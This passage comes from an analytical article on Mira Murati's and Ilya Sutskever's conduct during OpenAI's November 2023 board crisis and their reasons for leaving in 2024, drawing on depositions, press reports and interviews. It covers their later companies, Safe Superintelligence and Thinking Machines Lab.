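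But the directors were reluctant to give their reasons themselves, as *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts. They were asking Murati to defend the decision on her own authority, in front of hundreds of angry colleagues, when they would not explain it in public. She had no vote on it, and she later testified that she had pressed them for a fuller justification. Her text messages also don't fit well with the description "passive". She may have looked passive to Toner because she was working over the weekend to bring Altman back.

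Murati defended her actions in her deposition by saying that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she "was concerned about the company completely blowing up". She repeated the argument on 4 June 2026 at a Bloomberg technology conference in San Francisco. *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (The News International, 2026) called this her first major media appearance since leaving OpenAI. According to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, she said she had acted quickly once she realized that the board's decision might destroy the company, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not. She added that the situation looked chaotic from outside, but she had known at every moment that she had to provide stability, restore order and get the team back to work.

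Nobody can test what would have happened without her, but the employees' threat to leave made the danger real. Even Sutskever came to the same conclusion about the company's survival. But by signing the letter first and trying to get the directors to resign, Murati helped create the pressure she describes. Her explanation also covers only what she did after the dismissal, not the weeks before it, when she was giving the directors and Sutskever material against Altman.

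### Whether she changed sides

Meyer and Goldman (2024) wrote in *Mira Murati's exit sets the stage for OpenAI's reinvention* that Murati "quickly switched back to Team Altman", but noted that she denied having complained to the board. In Field's view, her documents "mostly confuse her own story". On this reading, she helped build the case for dismissing Altman and abandoned it when the staff revolted.

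The alternative is that Murati reported problems without asking the board to dismiss Altman, then tried to hold the company together when it did. Much of her recorded behaviour fits this better. In 2022 she took her complaints to Altman and proposed remedies. When she doubted his word about GPT-4 Turbo, she checked with Kwon and sent the model for review. She testified that she wanted Altman to stay, and she does not ask the directors to remove him in any message that has become public. By Toner's account, Murati was unsupportive from the start, so it is doubtful that she ever joined the directors' side.

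Murati's dealings with Sutskever are harder to explain as only an attempt to improve her working relationship with Altman. That aim alone gave her little reason to pass on a story about Altman's departure from Y Combinator years before. The story was useful mainly as evidence about his character. If Sutskever is right that he and Murati had long discussed removing Altman, she must also have known what Sutskever might do with it. His recollection is the only direct evidence of those discussions, but he had little to gain by inventing them, and the material she gave him makes his account believable.

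Murati probably wanted the directors to do something about Altman, and was at least willing to consider his removal, but had not committed herself to it. After they fired him, she judged that losing him would harm OpenAI more than keeping him. Her reversal was smaller than that of Sutskever, who had recommended the dismissal in writing and voted for it. But Sutskever admitted his part within three days and said he regretted it. Murati let her colleagues believe that the case against Altman was the board's alone, and when the Times reported otherwise four months later, she told them only part of what she had done.

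## Why Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI in 2024

Sutskever resigned on 14 May 2024, six months after the crisis, and Murati on 25 September. Both praised OpenAI as they left and later founded AI companies. Neither publicly blamed Altman or the events of November 2023, although press reports of both resignations mentioned the crisis.

### Sutskever's last six months

When Altman returned, he told staff that Sutskever's future role was still under discussion. Metz (2024), in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, attributes this statement to Sutskever, but it comes from the message Altman and Taylor published. That message could convey Altman's hope of keeping Sutskever, but it is not evidence of whether Sutskever wanted to stay.

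Sutskever lost his board seat but apparently kept his title, since OpenAI named a new chief scientist only when it announced his departure. It is unclear whether he was still doing the job. Altman called him "a credit to humanity" after the crisis, but questions remained about his future at the company, according to Brownell's *‘Shockingly painful’*. The Irish Times wrote in *OpenAI chief scientist is leaving the company* (2024) that his resignation ended "months of speculation".

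Sutskever's deposition adds little about the period between November 2023 and May 2024, and neither side seems to have asked what work he did then. WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed him for their review of Altman's dismissal. When Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, asked whether he had any reason to question the review's integrity, he said he had been "too removed from those procedures" to judge. He was referring to the review, so his answer does not show that he had stopped doing research.

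Sutskever announced his resignation on X. He called OpenAI's trajectory "miraculous" and said he was leaving for an unnamed project that was "very personally meaningful" to him. In a message published by OpenAI (2024), Altman called the parting "very sad" and Sutskever "a dear friend". Sutskever's successor was Jakub Pachocki, to whom Altman had allegedly made a conflicting promise about who would direct research.

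Jan Leike resigned the same week. He and Sutskever had led the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. That Friday, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (CBS News, *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns, says safety has "taken a backseat"*). He also complained that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups, and Leike joined Anthropic.

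Sutskever led the same team, but his farewell post suggests that he left for different reasons. In the post, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati.

The confidence Sutskever expressed in his post is weak evidence of what he thought. In 2023 he had said he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI", according to reporting by the journalist Karen Hao cited in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025). At trial he again said that Altman's conduct had not served the goal of safe AGI. He may have changed his mind for a time in 2024, or he may have wanted to be polite to former colleagues or to avoid damaging a company in which he held a large stake.

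### "A big new vision"

Sutskever testified in October 2025 about why he left OpenAI. "Ultimately, I had a big new vision," he told Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, "and it felt more suitable for a new company." Molo's next question was about Sutskever's shares. He did not ask what the vision was, why it did not suit OpenAI, or whether Altman's dismissal had anything to do with Sutskever's departure.

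Sutskever had launched that company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024, about a month after he resigned. The company said it would build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and sell nothing else first. When Molo asked about its purpose, Sutskever answered, "To do a new and different kind of research," and said he had "a new idea of how to do things" that he wanted to try. By September 2024 the company had raised $1 billion, or about $100 million per employee, according to Fortune (2024).

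The reason Sutskever gave under oath for leaving matches what he and Altman said in May 2024, when both mentioned a personally meaningful project, so he does not appear to have made it up for the lawsuit. But his word "ultimately" allows for other reasons, and a vision can seem "more suitable for a new company" because the old company has taken away the authority needed to pursue it.

CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* presented Sutskever's deposition as showing how years of tension and doubts about Altman's leadership "all led to his new venture". Sutskever described the tension and doubts but did not give them as his reasons for founding the company.

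The deposition also suggests that Sutskever still spoke to Altman and Brockman after he resigned. He thought he had last spoken to Altman ten months to a year before the deposition, which would be in late 2024, and to Brockman about fifteen months before it, in the summer of 2024.

Geoffrey Hinton, who had taught Sutskever at the University of Toronto, explained the conflict differently. He told Bloomberg in June 2024 that people interested in safety, like Sutskever, had wanted "significant resources" for it, and that people interested in profits, like Altman, had not. Hinton knew Sutskever well but had never worked at OpenAI. Leike's complaint about computing power supports Hinton's claim about resources, but neither man's statement establishes that a shortage was why Sutskever left.

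### Murati's ten further months

Murati returned to her post as chief technology officer in November 2023 and held it for ten more months. In public, she remained one of the company's most important leaders. Shortly before she left, OpenAI released a new voice feature and o1, a model designed to reason before answering. In her farewell note, she called them "the beginning of a new era in interaction and intelligence".

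Murati told Altman she was leaving on the morning of 25 September 2024 and announced it on X later that day. She wrote that there was no ideal time to leave "a place one cherishes", but that the moment felt right. She said she was leaving "to create the time and space to do my own exploration". She also thanked Altman and Brockman for trusting her to lead the technical organization (Brice, 2024, *OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati is stepping down*). Altman replied that it was "hard to overstate" how much she had meant to OpenAI. He said she had wanted to leave while the company was "in an upswing", but admitted the change was abrupt.

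Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, announced their exits the same day as Murati. Altman said the three had decided "independently of each other and amicably", and that the timing of Murati's decision made it sensible to announce the departures together. Zoph later helped Murati start her company, but that does not prove that they planned it together while at OpenAI, and neither of them appears to have said so.

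OpenAI was also preparing to change its structure. Earlier that month Altman had told staff that it would become a more conventional for-profit company. Meyer and Goldman described the plan as reported on the day Murati resigned: the nonprofit would keep only a minority share and lose control of the business, investors' profits would no longer have a limit, and Altman would receive shares for the first time. The company was seeking $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. (It dropped this version of the plan in May 2025, in favour of one that kept the nonprofit in control.)

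The timing makes the restructuring a possible reason for Murati's exit, and in 2022 she had objected to how Altman was pursuing revenue. But she did not mention the restructuring in the reported parts of her note. Meyer and Goldman suggested that investors would probably prefer a leadership team without anyone associated with the attempt to remove Altman, and pointed out that Murati was the last such executive. Her departure might therefore have been convenient for OpenAI, but that is not evidence that anyone pushed her out.

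### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati introduced her company, Thinking Machines Lab, in February 2025. She explained its purpose most fully in *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter*, an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang on 4 June 2026. She said she had started the company to build an advanced AI lab focused on collaboration between people and AI. In her view, other developers were concentrating on autonomous systems and had done too little to bring AI closer to what people know and intend.

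The company's "interaction models" are an early result. Most chatbots take turns with the user and receive no new input while working on an answer. Murati's models take in sound, text and video continuously, in 200-millisecond slices, and can respond at any point. This lets them handle interruptions and people talking at the same time, which she considers necessary to keep people involved in what AI systems do.

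Chang asked Murati whether she had left OpenAI running towards something or away from something. Murati said "most definitely" towards something, "once I figured out what the thing was". She said she had been lucky to work there and had eventually formed her own strong view of how to develop the technology.

If Murati worked out what she was running towards only later, as the second half of her answer suggests, the idea for Thinking Machines cannot fully explain why she resigned when she did. This fits her farewell note, in which she wrote of exploration and named no project. Sutskever, by contrast, already had a project when he left.

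When Chang turned to the board crisis, Murati said she stood by the feedback she had given the directors. She also said that in hindsight she would have paused to ask about their plan for the transition, because they had none. She did not connect any of this with her resignation, and she does not appear to have done so in any other public statement or in the reported parts of her sworn testimony.

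When Chang asked whether people should trust Altman, Murati said decision-making "should not hinge on one person" and called for checks and balances. She said this was partly why her lab had taken a more open approach. She did not say in that answer who could remove her as the lab's leader, or describe the lab's structure as a lesson from 2023.

Several important employees, including Zoph, returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines in January 2026, when the startup was worth $12 billion, Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*. In all, a third of the team has left, but the company has been preparing to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, according to Стаценко in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

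### How far the crisis explains the departures

The best reason to suspect that the resignations were connected to Altman is a New York Times report from March 2024. According to the report, the old directors had feared in 2023 that Sutskever and Murati would leave because of him. Both left within a year of the crisis. The newspaper's sources were anonymous and may have included former directors with an interest in justifying Altman's dismissal, but they made the claim before either resignation, so they were not speaking with hindsight.

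Distrust of Altman may have driven both departures, and it predated the crisis. Murati had complained to Altman in 2022, and Sutskever had considered his removal for at least a year before it happened. Either might have left in 2024 even if the board had never acted. The failed dismissal could have hastened their exits by showing that Altman would stay, or delayed Murati's by making her feel responsible for holding the company together.

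Many people with no known part in removing Altman also left. John Schulman, another co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. Brockman, who had resigned in protest at Altman's dismissal, was on leave. By late September, only two of the eleven co-founders were still working at OpenAI full-time, according to Meyer and Goldman. The company had grown from about 750 employees to at least 3,500, and one researcher who had recently left complained that it had become "just another flashy tech co". Former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that half of OpenAI's AI safety staff had left within months. With so many people leaving, Sutskever's and Murati's resignations need no special explanation, though the crisis may have unsettled some of the others too.

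Investors also gave senior OpenAI figures a strong incentive to leave. Sutskever raised $1 billion for a company with about ten employees and no product. Anyone in his position could pursue their own ideas without asking Altman or anyone else for computing power.

For Sutskever, the crisis probably still mattered. He lost his seat on the board, his role was left uncertain, and he had to work under a man he had tried to dismiss for lying. Hemmadi (2026) writes that he left "shortly after" the crisis, which makes the link look closer than it was. He left six months later, though his position was unsettled for all of that time. He testified under oath that he left to try a new kind of research, which is compatible with the crisis having mattered, because after November 2023 he was badly placed to lead that research at OpenAI. A shortage of resources for safety work may have added to his reasons,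 but the evidence for that comes from Leike and Hinton rather than from Sutskever himself.

The case is weaker for Murati. She returned to her old job for ten months, and she told colleagues in March 2024 that she and Altman worked well together. She is also less likely to have left over resources for safety. Brice mentions a report that she had warned the board of "a race to the bottom on safety", but she testified that her criticism of Altman was entirely about management.

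Distrust may still have contributed. Hao reported that Murati had said in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman "leading us to AGI", which is hard to reconcile with her later testimony that she had wanted him to remain chief executive. If Hao's report is accurate, Murati spent those ten months working for someone she did not trust with the company's main goal. That would be a good reason to leave without having decided what to do next, but she has never said it was why she left.
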